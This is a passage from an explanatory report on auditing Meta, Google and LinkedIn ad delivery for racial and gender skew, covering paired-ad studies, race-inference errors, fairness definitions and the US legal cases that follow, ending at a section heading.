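*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), a newer study, paired for-profit colleges with public ones to test how Meta delivers college ads. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and the researchers wanted to know whether delivery would repeat that pattern. They matched colleges that admitted about half or more of their applicants and offered online, part-time degrees, such as Strayer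 University and Colorado State University.

With neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the ads used the kind of pictures the colleges use themselves. It also appeared in ads for three for-profit colleges that had faced action from the US Department of Education over predatory practices. Seeing such ads too often may be harmful, since students who enrol may end up worse off. Meta's system for reducing skew in housing, job and credit ads does not cover education ads.

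Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied real Google search ads run by a US state agency. The agency was advertising a website for small business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns with the same ads, keywords and daily budget. In one, it asked Google for as many clicks as possible, and in the other, for as many "conversions", meaning a further click on a useful link within the site. Over 31 weeks, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign, counting only users whom Google had labelled male or female.

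The 55% figure alone is weak evidence that the platform causes the skew. A search ad appears only when someone types in a relevant term, so perhaps more men were searching for business advice. The difference between the campaigns is more informative, because they used the same search terms. Men also clicked more often in the click campaign, which is consistent with Google using predicted clicks to decide who saw the ad. But the two campaigns could compete with each other, and Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the cause. They also found evidence that price plays a role, because when they later ran separate campaigns for each sex, 1,000 impressions cost more for women than for men.

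The study has a measurement problem that paired tests on Meta largely avoid. Google infers many users' gender from their browsing and labels the rest "unknown". These users are not a random sample and may be poorer or more often non-binary, so leaving them out could make the skew look larger or smaller than it was.

### Measuring race from outside

Facebook's reports leave out race but include location, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. They divided North Carolina's main media markets, the areas Facebook uses in its reports, into two sets. They used the state's voter records to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from places such as Raleigh and Wilmington and about 890,000 Black voters from places such as Charlotte and Greensboro.

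They uploaded the list and ran an ad to it. If Facebook reported a view in Raleigh, the viewer was almost certainly one of the white voters, while a viewer in Charlotte was almost certainly one of the Black voters. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen markets, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the team could not assign a race to those viewers.

But a difference between cities can now look like a difference between races. If people in Charlotte are more interested in luxury flats, the luxury ad will seem to favour Black users. Auditors can check for this by building a second audience with the cities swapped, so that the Black voters are from Raleigh and the white voters are from Charlotte, and running every ad to both audiences. The apparent racial skew will change direction in the second audience if it comes from a difference between cities, but not if it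 is really about race.

Ali and colleagues did this for the housing ads but not for the job ads, which went only to the larger, one-way audience. Their racial figures for lumber, taxi and janitor jobs are therefore less certain than those for housing. The figures by sex do not have this weakness, because Facebook reported sex directly.

Voter records also leave out everyone who is not registered, and only a few states include race in them. Elsewhere, an auditor has to infer race. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

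As a simplified example with two groups, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds become 40 × 2 to 60 × 1, or 80 to 60, which is a 57% chance of being Black. An auditor who has to sort people into two lists might put everyone with more than a 50% chance of being Black on the list of Black people. That list would include everyone with this surname in this neighbourhood, although 43% of them are white.

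### How wrong guesses about race hide skew

Imana and colleagues measured these errors by applying BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. They used a 50% cut-off, as Meta does in its system for reducing skew. Of the people BISG classed as Black, 47% were white and 3% were from other groups. Of those it classed as white, 14% were Black and 3% were from other groups.

They proved that, under their assumptions, errors in inferred race make an audit understate any skew that exists but never make it measure skew where there is none. They had expected the errors to exaggerate skew in some cases and hide it in others. The proof assumes that delivery responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour closely tied to it, and not to the race that BISG infers.

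A hypothetical example using their error rates shows why. An auditor builds one list of 15,000 people inferred to be Black and another of 15,000 inferred to be white. A neutral ad reaches 10% of everyone, while the ad paired with it reaches 9% of Black people and 11% of everyone else.

| Lists used | Ad | People reached on Black list | People reached on white list | Black list's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
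| Accurate | Neutral | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Accurate | Skewed | 1,350 | 1,650 | 45% |
| Inferred | Neutral | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Inferred | Skewed | 1,500 | 1,608 | 48.3% |

Only 7,500 of the people on the inferred Black list are Black, so the ad reaches 675 of them and 825 others. On the inferred white list, 2,100 people are Black, and the ad reaches 189 of them and 1,419 others. These errors make the two lists more alike, which reduces the measured skew from 5 percentage points to 1.7. They also reduce z from 3.9 to 1.4, so the auditor would report no significant skew.

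The correction works backwards from the known error rates. Call the share of Black people reached x and the share of everyone else y. The two counts for the skewed ad then give two equations:

7,500x + 7,500y = 1,500

2,100x + 12,900y = 1,608

Solving them gives x = 9% and y = 11%, the true rates. The auditor can then estimate how many Black and white people each ad really reached and run the z-test on those numbers. In this example, z rises to about 3.6.

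Imana and colleagues tested the correction in simulations. With an audience of 10,000 (about 650 viewers per ad), the uncorrected test missed skews in which Black users were 8% to 26% less likely to see the ad than under neutral delivery, while the corrected test found them. Larger audiences and a stricter BISG cut-off both narrowed the range of missed skews. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% reduced the white share of the inferred Black list from 47% to 38%. However, a stricter cut-off excludes people whose names and addresses are weak evidence of their race, so building a large enough audience takes more effort.

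The corrected estimate of the skew's size is more useful than the corrected z. In the example, the estimated gap between y and x is the difference between the two counts, 108, divided by 5,400. Any chance variation in the counts is divided by the same number, so the correction enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate. But the z-test is calculated as if the corrected numbers were actual counts. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not carry this uncertainty into the final test, and they have not yet tried it on real ads. Until someone does, a skew that is significant only after correction is a reason to run a larger audit. The evidence is stronger if the skew was already significant before correction, because inference errors would have made it look smaller.

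### How an audit can go wrong

Several faults can produce a false result even when the arithmetic is right. Most of them leave signs that a reader can look for.

| Fault | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-competition | The auditor's own ads bid for the same slot. A user slightly keener on one ad sees it whenever the two meet, which can exaggerate the gap. | The gap shrinks when each ad goes to a separate random half of the audience. |
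| Different rival bids | The ads run at different times or in different places, so other advertisers compete harder against one of them. | Two identical ads run under the same two sets of conditions also reach different audiences. |
| Small budgets | Few people see the ads, and those who do are the cheapest to reach. | Margins of error are wide, repeat runs disagree, and the mix changes as the budget rises. |
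| Unequal match rates | The auditor uploads equal numbers from each group, but more of one group have accounts that the platform can find. | A neutral ad reaches an uneven audience. |

A fair comparison of two ads needs the same audience, so it is hard to completely prevent the ads from competing with each other. Splitting one large list into random halves is a good compromise, since the halves should differ only by chance. Ali and colleagues used separate random lists for repeated copies of an ad, then reran some of the experiments with all US users eligible for every ad. The skews were similar, so competition between their own ads probably did not cause them.

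Unequal match rates are most misleading when an auditor compares a single ad's audience with the uploaded list. Facebook did not report how many voters of each race it had matched, so Ali and colleagues could not know whether the matched users were still evenly split between Black and white voters, as their list was. Their neutral ad for the year's best albums reached a 45% white audience, which could reflect match rates, time spent online or delivery. Ads for country and hip-hop albums, targeted at the same list, reached audiences that were 80% and 13% white. Match rates affected all three ads equally, so they cannot explain that difference.

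## Telling unlawful skew from differences in qualification or interest

An audit can show that a platform caused a skew without showing that anyone did anything wrong. In the 2019 experiments, Facebook delivered ads for country albums to an audience that was 80% white and ads for hip-hop albums to one that was 13% white. The most likely reason was that it had predicted people's taste in music, which few people would call discrimination.

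Platforms defend skewed job ads in similar ways. In 2021, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". The strongest version of this defence is that some groups include more people who are qualified for an offer or who want it. If most people with a bus licence are men, an ad shown to licence holders will reach mostly men, but a woman with a licence will be as likely to see it as a man with one.

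### Ruling out differences in qualification

The 2019 experiments could not rule out differences in qualification as the cause of the skew. Lumber work and supermarket work need different skills, so Facebook could have replied that it sent each ad to people who could do the job. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for qualifications by advertising the same kind of job at two employers, one of which had a much more male workforce. Anyone qualified for one job should be qualified for the other, so qualifications would not justify showing the two ads to different proportions of men and women. But a model trained on past behaviour might still associate one employer with men.

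The team ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They spent up to $50 on each ad and repeated each pair with three audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records. They counted a gap as significant if z exceeded 1.96, which chance alone would produce in about 1 test in 20.

| Job | More male employer | Less male employer | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
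|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (under 50% men) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (81% men) | Netflix (65% men in technical jobs) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (82% men in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (38% men in jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Facebook's delivery skewed by gender in the same direction as the workforces. The Domino's ad, for example, reached relatively more men than the Instacart ad, and the z-statistic for the sales jobs was 11 or more. The workforce figures are rough, since the one for Domino's comes from a British pay report and those for the sales jobs describe whole industries. But the team used them only to predict which ad in each pair would reach relatively more men, so errors in them could not have created the skew.

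These ads used the conversion objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to apply, so Facebook could say it was only doing what the employer asked. The team repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew. The employer's choice of objective seems to add to the skew but not fully explain it.

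The argument depends on how well the jobs in each pair match. The two driving jobs are the most convincing pair. An engineer at a chipmaker may need different skills from one at a streaming company, and selling cars takes different knowledge from selling rings. Still, all three pairs gave the same result, and a platform that wanted to attribute the skew to qualifications would have to name the qualification that differs.

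### Whether LinkedIn shows that skew is avoidable

Eight of the nine LinkedIn runs showed no significant skew. The ninth barely passed the significance threshold (z = 2.15), and the paper reports that it skewed in the opposite direction from the workforces. Nine tests at this threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so that result is weak evidence of skew.

The LinkedIn tests would probably have caught a very large skew, but they could have missed a moderate one. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the team inferred it from their counties, and in the run that the paper breaks down, LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 44% of impressions. Women received 54.5% of the remaining impressions for Instacart and 49.2% for Domino's. That 5.3-point gap is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the true gap could have been zero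 or nearly 12 points.

In The Independent's *Study* (2021), Korolova offered two explanations for the contrast between LinkedIn and Facebook. LinkedIn may have been deliberately reducing bias, or Facebook may have been better at picking up real-world patterns and perpetuating them. If the first is right, Facebook could probably have done the same, but if the second is right, avoiding skew might mean accepting less accurate predictions. LinkedIn said the findings matched its internal review, but the researchers knew of no public claim that its ad system included fairness measures.

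In either case, a large platform was selling job ads without the strong skew found on Facebook. The comparison does not show how many clicks or applications LinkedIn gave up, if any, and it did not test for skew by race.

### When one offer is worse than the other

The more closely an auditor matches two jobs, the less anyone loses by seeing an ad for one instead of the other. A woman who sees the Instacart ad but not the Domino's ad still learns about a delivery job. To show harm as well as skew, an auditor needs two offers that are equally open to applicants but differ in quality.

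The 2024 education study does this with colleges. Imana and colleagues cite research finding that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often, and earn less, than comparable students elsewhere. If ad delivery shows Black users more ads for those colleges and white users more ads for public ones, both groups see college ads but Black users see worse offers. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Meta over college ads, relies on the study.

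The team looked for colleges with at least 5,000 students that already advertised on Meta, and matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones. Five of the six admitted at least 73% of applicants, and the sixth, Monroe College, admitted 49%. Each pair of ads went to 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. The team then repeated the test with the locations of the Black and white voters swapped. The figures below show, for each run, how many percentage points larger the Black share of the audience was for the for-profit college's ad than for the public college's ad.

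| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Neutral pictures | Colleges' own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Every gap except the 2-point one was statistically significant and remained so after a correction for multiple tests. The study also counted people instead of impressions. When the team built audiences from Florida and North Carolina instead of from areas within North Carolina, the Strayer and Monroe gaps remained significant with neutral pictures, but neither American InterContinental gap did.

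The neutral pictures are the better test of the platform. For the other version, the team chose a for-profit ad with a Black face and a public-college ad with a white one, because those types were more common in the colleges' own advertising. The larger gaps in that version reflect the colleges' choices as well as Meta's response to them. The same caution applies to the three colleges that had faced government action over their marketing, since those tests also used the colleges' own ads. The Black share of DeVry's audience was 8 points higher than that of Colorado State's in both runs, and Grand Canyon's was 5 points higher than Fort Hays State's. Keiser's was only 1 or 2 points higher than Arizona State's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

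Academic qualifications can explain little of this skew, because most of these colleges accept nearly everyone. Familiarity might explain more. Nearly four in five Strayer students are Black, so a Black user may be more likely to know someone who studied there. Imana and colleagues tried to limit such effects by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people who had no particular link to the colleges' locations, but could not remove them.

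### The case for relevance

Both studies therefore leave open whether the groups differ in interest. Men may be more interested in working for Domino's, and Black users may be more interested in Strayer. If so, showing everyone the same ads would make them less relevant to some users.

Suppose that among the 400,000 people eligible for the bus company's ad, 60,000 men and 20,000 women are interested in driving work. Interested people click on the ad 5.5% of the time, and everyone else 0.5% of the time. The average click rate is 2% for men and 1% for women. The table compares four ways of showing the ad once to each of 10,000 people. All the numbers are invented.

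| How the platform picks people | Expected clicks | Women in the audience | Keen woman's chance of seeing the ad | Keen man's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| By each sex's average click rate | 200 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| By each person's own interest | 550 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal numbers of keen men and keen women | 550 | 50% | 25% | 8.3% |

Delivery by personal interest brings almost four times as many clicks as random delivery, so each click costs the advertiser much less. A small employer might not be able to afford the ad otherwise. Users also see fewer ads they don't want.

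A fairness rule that ignores users' preferences can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) points out that a platform forced to treat everyone alike may give everyone what the majority prefers. The paper also proves that the loss can be large. If there are ten possible ads, and each user wants only one of them, with a tenth of users wanting each ad, then giving everyone the same mix achieves at most a tenth of the satisfaction of giving each person their favourite.

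### A group's average is not a person's interest

The example supports delivering ads based on each person's interest, but not on the average interest of their group. If the platform treats every woman as having a 1% chance of clicking, it shows the ad to no women, so the 20,000 keen women don't see it because other women are less interested. The bus company also gets only 200 clicks instead of 550.

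The US Supreme Court rejected a similar use of averages in *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 case about segregated railway dining cars. It held that limited demand from Black passengers did not excuse turning one away, because "it is no answer to the particular passenger" that people like him are served on average. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, cites this ruling and argues that the same reasoning applies to algorithms that control access to opportunities. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case against Meta. *Henderson* arose under transport law, so it supports the principle more directly than it supports a claim against a platform.

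A difference in average interest may also be real but too small to justify the skew. Men make up 75% of the keen people in the example, so relevance could explain an audience that is 75% men but not one that is 95% men. Auctions can easily exaggerate a difference in this way. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) shows that when the highest value always wins, two users who are alike in most respects can see completely different job ads.

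The defence also covers only skew that comes from predictions, not skew caused by rival bids.

### What clicks leave out

A platform rarely knows what someone wants and usually predicts it from clicks and other behaviour. As Korolova told The Independent, "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user whether they are likely to engage."

People click out of curiosity, and they scroll past jobs they might have taken on reflection. The skew also depends on which action the platform counts. Corpus and Koenecke's search ads reached a larger share of men when the agency asked for clicks than when it asked for conversions. A platform that defends a skew on grounds of relevance should therefore say which action it predicted and why that action is a good sign of interest in the offer.

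Past exclusion can also shape the predictions. A model that underestimates women's interest in driving jobs will show the ads to few women, so it will collect little data that could correct the mistake. Imana and colleagues suggest a similar process for colleges. For-profit colleges have long aimed their marketing at Black people, and Meta's system draws on the behaviour of similar users, so a Black user may get a high score for a for-profit ad because earlier advertisers targeted Black people. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers could not see the scores.

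Meta accepts part of this argument. Its 2023 paper acknowledges that people's preferences may reflect historical injustice, as in American housing, and that fixing errors in the models would not necessarily remove the resulting differences. A platform therefore may not be able to justify skewed delivery just by showing that its predictions are accurate.

The argument that skewed ad delivery reflects relevance is weakest where it rests on the choices of users who never saw the ad. Ignoring a job ad is a choice, even if a hasty one, but users can make that choice only if they see the ad.

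A platform could measure interest more fairly by showing an ad to a random sample of eligible men and women and comparing what share of each group applies. This would remove the effect of the platform's own earlier delivery decisions, but not the effect of exclusion elsewhere. An outside advertiser can't run this test, because the platform decides who sees the ad.

### Combining fairness with preferences

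Kim and colleagues try to allow for people's preferences without letting a platform use them as an excuse. They start from a rule called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment. If π(i) is the set of chances that person i has of seeing each ad, the rule is:

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here D measures how different two people's chances are, and d measures how different the people are in relevant ways, such as their qualifications. If two people are equally qualified, d is zero and they must have the same chances. This requirement is too strict if one wants to see job ads and the other prefers ads for toys.

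Preference-informed fairness relaxes the rule. For each pair of people, there must be some alternative set of chances, p, that meets two conditions:

1. Giving p to person i would satisfy individual fairness: D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j).
2. Person i likes their actual chances at least as much as p.

The platform may treat two similar people differently only if the difference suits both of them.

In the bus example, suppose everyone is equally qualified and people who are not keen would rather not see the ad. Delivery by personal interest passes because keen men and keen women have the same chance of seeing the ad, even though 75% of the audience are men. Delivery by each sex's average interest fails because a keen woman has no chance of seeing the ad and would prefer the 5% chance a man has. Showing the ad to equal numbers of keen men and women also fails, because a keen man has only a third of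 a keen woman's chance. Anyone who wants an evenly split audience therefore needs a further reason, such as repairing the effects of past exclusion.

Kim and colleagues also sketch a version that compares groups, but it would offer little protection when an ad reaches only a small part of its audience. It allows unequal rates if the platform could have made them equal without making any woman better off. In the example, an ad shown to 10,000 men and no women would pass, because the platform could have matched the men's rate by adding 10,000 women who did not want the ad. The version that compares individuals would not allow this, because it applies to each woman who wants the ad separately.

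The main difficulty is that the method assumes the platform knows what people want. If the platform estimates this from clicks, the estimates will have the same problems as clicks, and Kim and colleagues warn that they may be less accurate for a minority. Someone must also decide what makes two people similar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some legal settings may require equal treatment even when it goes against individual preferences. For now, the idea is more useful as a standard for judging a platform's explanation than as a test for outsiders, who cannot see users' preferences or how likely each user is to see each ad.

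### Do differences even out across many ads?

In the summary of Brody, an opponent, Meta also defends its delivery by saying that any discrepancies "will even out at scale". The claim is still worth testing. Some skew in a single ad is certainly noise. Meta lists traffic spikes and randomness among the causes of uneven delivery, and says the causes are hard to separate.

Random skew shrinks toward zero when averaged over many ads, but systematic skew does not. If each ad's skew varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 400 independent ads would have a standard deviation of only half a point. An average skew of 3 points would then be strong evidence of systematic skew.

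A zero average would not rule out skew either, because skews in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose men see 700 ads for driving jobs and 300 for cashier jobs, while women see 300 and 700. Each group sees 1,000 job ads, but men and women see a different mix of jobs. Similarly, Black and white users could see equal numbers of the college ads but for different colleges.

The public evidence points against the claim. In all six college pairs, the for-profit ad skewed towards Black users, which would happen 1 time in 64 if each pair were equally likely to skew either way. But the pairs shared three public colleges, so they were not fully independent, and the researchers chose them because they expected a skew. Brody also cites Carnegie Mellon University research on credit ads with neutral targeting, which found that 58% of the ads reached a greater percentage of men than of women, even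 though women received more ads on average. Some ads skewed towards women, but too few to balance those that skewed towards men.

To test the claim properly, Meta would need to release three kinds of data:

- For every job, housing, credit and education ad, the number of people eligible and the number reached, by sex and estimated race.
- Details of each offer, such as occupation, pay, loan terms or type of college, so that analysts can average the skew among similar offers instead of across all ads.
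- Totals for a random sample of users over several months, showing how many good offers each person was eligible for and how many they saw.

The distribution of offers within a group matters because the group's average can look even while many of its members see almost no good offers. Meta could add noise to the figures to protect users' privacy.

### What an auditor must show

Not all of the burden falls on the auditor. Under disparate impact law, Imana and colleagues note, a significant disparity can shift the burden to the platform to justify it. An auditor who wants to call a skew discriminatory should still be able to show the following:

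1. **The platform caused the skew.** Paired ads differ by more than chance allows, and the result holds with a new audience.
2. **Qualifications do not explain it.** The two offers have the same entry requirements, or the people compared are equally qualified.
3. **The advertiser's choices do not explain it.** The skew remains with neutral pictures and the reach objective.
4. **Personal interest does not explain its size.** The best evidence comes from random showings. If only the platform could run that test, the auditor should ask for the results and say plainly that interest remains a possible explanation.
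5. **Someone loses by it.** The group sees fewer good offers or more harmful ones, and similar ads do not make up the difference.

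## Establishing that the platform has a legal duty

Even if an auditor proved that Meta shows bus-driver ads mostly to men, and that differences in qualifications or interest don't explain it, that would not show that Meta broke the law. Discrimination law mostly regulates employers, landlords and lenders, and a platform is none of these. The bus company is an employer, but it asked for the ad to be shown to everyone. A claim against the platform needs a law that covers companies distributing someone else's offer. In the United States, the claim must also overcome a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

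### Housing: the 2019 charge and the 2022 complaint

The Fair Housing Act is the easiest federal law to apply to a platform. It bans ads that state a preference based on race, sex or certain other traits, and it forbids making a home "unavailable" to someone because of those traits. Neither rule applies only to landlords.

In March 2019, after an investigation, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development formally charged Facebook with breaking this law. Much of the charge dealt with targeting, but the department also objected to delivery. It argued that a landlord who chose a broad audience still might not reach one, because Facebook would not show the ad to groups it considered unlikely to respond. Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, so the housing department referred it to the Justice Department.

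The Justice Department sued in June 2022. It objected to three parts of Meta's system:

- **Targeting options.** Meta let and encouraged advertisers to decide who was eligible by using traits that the Fair Housing Act protects.
- **Audience tools.** Lookalike audiences and Special Ad Audiences judged similarity in ways that drew on protected traits.
- **Delivery.** Meta's models relied partly on protected traits to choose which eligible people saw a housing ad.

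The department argued that this was both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It had also run its own delivery test, according to a later lawsuit against Meta by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group. Investigators ran 150 housing ads aimed at people near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. The eligible users were similar in income, sex, age and location, but Meta still disproportionately showed ads for homes in the mostly white town to white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

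The government said further tests ruled out users' expressed interest in living in one town or the other as the cause. Outside researchers have struggled to rule out interest, so this would be valuable evidence. However, Meta settled the day the government sued, so no court weighed this evidence or decided whether the Fair Housing Act applies to ad delivery. The settlement created court-enforceable duties for housing ads, but it set no precedent for job or college ads.

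### Section 230 and the platform's own conduct

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In 2008 it protected the classified-ads site Craigslist when civil rights lawyers sued over housing posts with phrases such as "no minorities". A newspaper that printed the same words could have been liable.

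Many courts use a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 appeals court ruling. Section 230 applies if the answer to every question is yes:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did someone else provide the information at issue?

Meta clearly meets the first condition. The argument is about the other two.

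The case against immunity is that delivery is the platform's own conduct. A woman who never saw the bus company's ad objects to Meta's decision to show it to other people, which the bus company had no part in. She has no complaint about the ad's text, which is lawful, and Meta could not fix the problem by editing or removing the ad.

Platforms answer that choosing what each reader sees is a publisher's main job. A newspaper editor decides which story goes on the front page, they argue, and an algorithm makes the same kind of choice for each user. They add that they would have nothing to deliver if an advertiser had not supplied the ad.

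Courts have accepted both arguments.

| Case | What the platform allegedly did | Did Section 230 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) | Made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then filtered housing listings by the answers | No, because the site helped to create the discrimination |
| *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Recommended posts by Hamas to users | Yes, because matching content to users is part of publishing |
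| *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) | Used age and sex to decide who saw insurance ads | No, at an early stage of the case |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it | No, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) | Recommended racist material to a man who murdered nine churchgoers | Yes, because arranging content is part of publishing |

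*Liapes* is the closest case to the bus company's. Samantha Liapes, then 48, said Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. Her claim covered both Facebook's delivery algorithm and the targeting options it offered insurers, and a California appeals court let it proceed. But the insurers had allegedly targeted by age and sex too, so the ruling does not concern delivery alone.

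In *Force* and *M.P.*, the harm came from what the posts said. A claimant who was never shown a lawful job ad can argue that her claim is different because it has nothing to do with content. But the judges in both cases also reasoned that sorting and arranging other people's content is publishing, and Meta can argue that this covers harmless ads too. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds, so for now the answer depends on where the claimant sues.

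### Job ads and the Real Women in Trucking charge

Federal employment law is harder to apply to a platform. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers employers, unions and employment agencies. It defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or job opportunities for workers. Meta can argue that it sells advertising space and does not refer candidates to employers. But Meta does more than a newspaper that prints a job ad, because it looks for the people most likely to apply.

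Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women truck drivers, filed a charge against Meta through its lawyers with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal employment regulator. The organisation accused Meta of "systemic gender and age discrimination in advertising jobs on Facebook" and asked for a thorough investigation. Such a charge can lead to a settlement or a lawsuit, but it does not establish that Meta broke the law.

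The lawyers described it as a "pattern or practice" charge. In US employment law, that usually means accusing a company of treating people worse as its normal way of operating, which requires proof of intent. Disparate impact would be easier to show with an audit, but two federal appeals courts have held that older job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims against employers under the federal age discrimination law.

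### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact has also lost the support of the federal agencies that used to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers who had filed those charges could still sue, but without help from the commission's investigators or lawyers.

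An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect differs by field:

- **Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Only Congress can remove it, and private claimants can still use it.
- **Housing.** The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, though it required proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. In January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own regulation on the subject. Withdrawal would leave the Supreme Court's ruling in place but remove detailed guidance on how to prove a claim.
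- **Credit.** The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, so claimants have depended heavily on a federal regulation. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing that regulation to rule such claims out.

Anyone preparing a housing or credit claim should check the current version of these regulations. The change matters most for credit claims, which have no Supreme Court ruling to rely on instead.

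State law offers an alternative. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing, employment, lending and public accommodations. California's employment regulations have applied expressly to automated decision systems since October 2025, and their examples include systems that direct job ads to particular groups. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment. The Illinois rule puts the duty on the employer rather than the platform, and the employer may not be able to see how Meta delivers its ad.

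Some state laws are less useful. California's Unruh Act, for example, generally requires intentional discrimination. Liapes could rely on it because she alleged that Facebook deliberately built age and sex into its system.

Brody, who helped develop the Equal Rights Center's case, argues that state consumer protection law could fill part of the gap. Most states forbid unfair or deceptive trade practices, and an unfairness claim has a different legal test from a disparate impact claim, so it might survive even if courts narrow disparate impact. Brody points to two 1968 decisions in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. The comparison is less exact for a platform, which may not know that its model is steering ads by race, because those landlords knew they were turning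 Black tenants away.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center sued Meta in the District of Columbia in February 2025 over the delivery of college ads, which federal laws on housing, employment and credit do not cover. Brody calls the case the first to challenge discrimination by Meta in education advertising. It is also one of the few to focus on delivery alone.

The Equal Rights Center claims that Meta discriminated by race in violation of the D.C. Human Rights Act, and that this was also an unfair trade practice under the district's consumer law. It also claims that Meta deceived its users about how it chooses ads. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissing the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

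At this stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. A case can continue even if success looks "very remote and unlikely". Williams therefore did not find that Meta steers ads by race, or that anyone in the district lost an opportunity because of it.

#### Facebook as a public accommodation

A public accommodation is a business that must serve everyone without discrimination. The federal law lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and a social network does not fit easily among them. The D.C. law is much broader, covering any person or place that provides a service to someone in the district, even if it has no physical location or the service is free.

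The Equal Rights Center argues that personalised ads are part of Facebook's service. Users learn about opportunities they would not have looked for, and give Facebook their personal data in return. If Black users receive worse offers, they get a worse service in exchange for the same data. This argument avoids the difficulty with Title VII, because the claim concerns how Meta treats its own users and does not require Meta to be a college or a college's agent.

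Meta argued that the court should apply a narrower provision of the Human Rights Act that forbids ads indicating a business will refuse to serve someone. Williams held that this provision did not apply, because the Equal Rights Center was not complaining about the content of any ad.

#### Disparate treatment

The Human Rights Act forbids denying someone equal service "wholly or partially for a discriminatory reason", so race does not have to be the main reason. The Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta delivers college ads based partly on users' actual or perceived race, or on proxies for it.

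It supports this with evidence that Meta has the data to infer race. Users join groups such as "Common Black College Application". A piece of Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, an American college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. Meta also used to offer advertisers a category called "African-American Culture". A 2021 study found that this category reached African Americans even more accurately than the "ethnic affinity" label Meta had dropped.

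None of this shows that the delivery system uses race to decide who sees a college ad. The 2024 audit that prompted the lawsuit does not show it either, because it measured who received the ads without access to the model. The Equal Rights Center will probably need Meta's internal records to prove this part of the case.

Williams called the allegation "archetypal" and held that it was enough for the case to continue. Brody reads the decision as accepting claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. That is a fair reading of the outcome, but Williams did not separately discuss what would prove intent when a model makes the decision.

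#### Disparate impact

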